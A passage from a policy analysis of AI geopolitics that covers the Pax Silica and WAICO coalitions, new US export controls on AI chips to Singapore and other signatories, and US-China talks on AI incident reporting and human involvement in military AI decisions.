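Pax Silica grew from seven founders to 25 signatories in about eight months, and WAICO grew from 29 to 38 in less than a month. This growth shows that many governments will join a group that requires little of them, but it is not evidence that either group persuaded a state to accept a limit it would otherwise have refused.

The Netherlands is the most useful case because it had something to concede. It is home to ASML, and the United States wants it to restrict the company's sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China. In May, the Dutch trade minister insisted that every country is responsible for its own laws. According to Tom's Hardware, the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica Declaration while talks on this dispute were still going on. It went from "non-signing partner" to signatory in about six months without first settling the issue that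 mattered most to Washington.

WAICO requires even less of its members. They do not have to promise not to train frontier models. Few of them could train one, and only China would have given up much by making that promise.

Joining can still provoke opposition at home, even when the declaration is non-binding. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports large protests in the Philippines against Pax Silica and a proposed hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The protesters were reacting to the planned construction rather than to the wording of a declaration.

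### New chip controls for three signatories

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day BIS, the American export control agency, released a rule that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November and covers Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-related companies.

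Two other signatories, the UAE and Israel, also face new restrictions. Chips for the UAE now need a licence unless the transaction involves only entities that the US government has already approved. Israeli companies that design advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, so factories need a licence to transfer certain chips made for them unless the designer already has a separate "approved" status. All three countries were outside the favoured group under the AI Diffusion rule, which the new rule formally rescinds.

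BIS justified the licences for the five countries by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there might end up with Chinese or other restricted users. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips for data centres anywhere that rent substantial computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Under the assumptions used above for Forethought's threshold, 750 H100s would take about 105 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the American rule restricts much less computing power than a frontier run needs.

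The five countries BIS chose include members of both groups. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica, the American group, while Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia helped to found WAICO, the Chinese one. Thailand is on neither group's published list of members. Membership of Pax Silica did not keep Singapore off the BIS list, and there is no sign that BIS chose Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia because they had joined WAICO.

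An American official could argue, perhaps correctly, that the rule carries out the San Francisco Declaration, whose signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies from illicit transfer. But Singapore would have expected partners to discuss such a measure in the new working groups before one of them imposed it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Singaporean government is reviewing the controls.

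The chip rule may change governments' conduct more than Pax Silica has. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that BIS will examine each licence application separately and consider how well the destination enforces export controls and cooperates with the agency. Singapore can therefore improve its chances by tightening its own checks. A week earlier, the trade minister of Malaysia, a WAICO founder, had announced that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which is the kind of information an AGI project's inspectors would want. Malaysia may have hoped to avoid American controls, but the US still included it among the five countries.

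Singapore's experience suggests that an AGI project's promise of chips is worth little to an applicant if one member can block the delivery under its own export law. The applicant should ask for a clause that exempts deliveries approved by the project from members' national controls. The United States would resist such a clause, particularly for countries where it suspects smuggling.

### Does Pax Silica isolate China?

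The Chinese government presents Pax Silica as an attempt to exclude China. The day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accuses them of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

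The US State Department has described Pax Silica as a positive-sum partnership that is "not about isolating others" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*). Neither the main declaration nor the San Francisco text mentions China, and signatories remain free to trade with it.

Both texts nevertheless object to "non-market" practices, a familiar American complaint about China. Neither sets conditions that China could meet to join. The signatories describe themselves as trusted or aligned partners, and existing participants decide who qualifies. Pax Silica's design therefore excludes China, though the declarations do it little material harm. American export controls have a far larger effect on China's access to chips, and they would apply even if Pax Silica did not exist.

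China gives up much less by inviting all countries to join WAICO than the United States would by making a similar offer. China has no lead in advanced chips to protect, and it already gives away many of its models. The American government could join WAICO with one vote out of 39, but China designed, hosts and partly funds the organisation. Neither government has invited the other to join a group on terms that the other helped write.

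### Talks between rivals outside any group

The United States and China have made some progress in direct talks. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. The two governments then agreed in principle to explore such a channel. Sources told Reuters that by mid-November it was not yet working and communication still depended on direct contact between senior officials.

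Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the talks there would also cover how to share methods for testing advanced systems. Rivals can discuss testing methods fairly safely. An American laboratory could explain how it checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks without revealing the model's weights or how it was trained.

The clearest result of the meeting concerned military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's account that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no inspections, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation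 or merely approved it. A Chinese summary of the meeting, described in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, called more generally for keeping AI under human control.

The talks continued despite a dispute that might have ended them, over the new chip rule that took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry had said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese summary did not mention chips. Bessent insisted that the agreement on military decisions would not affect competition between the two countries and promised that limits on China's remote access to chips would be in place.

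Separating safety from membership helped both sides. Neither had to accept the other's trade rules or admit the other's officials to a laboratory, and no third country could veto the talks. But the arrangement gives neither China nor the United States any influence over what the other's companies build. If either government believed the other was close to AGI, it would still have a reason to race, even with a channel for reporting accidents.
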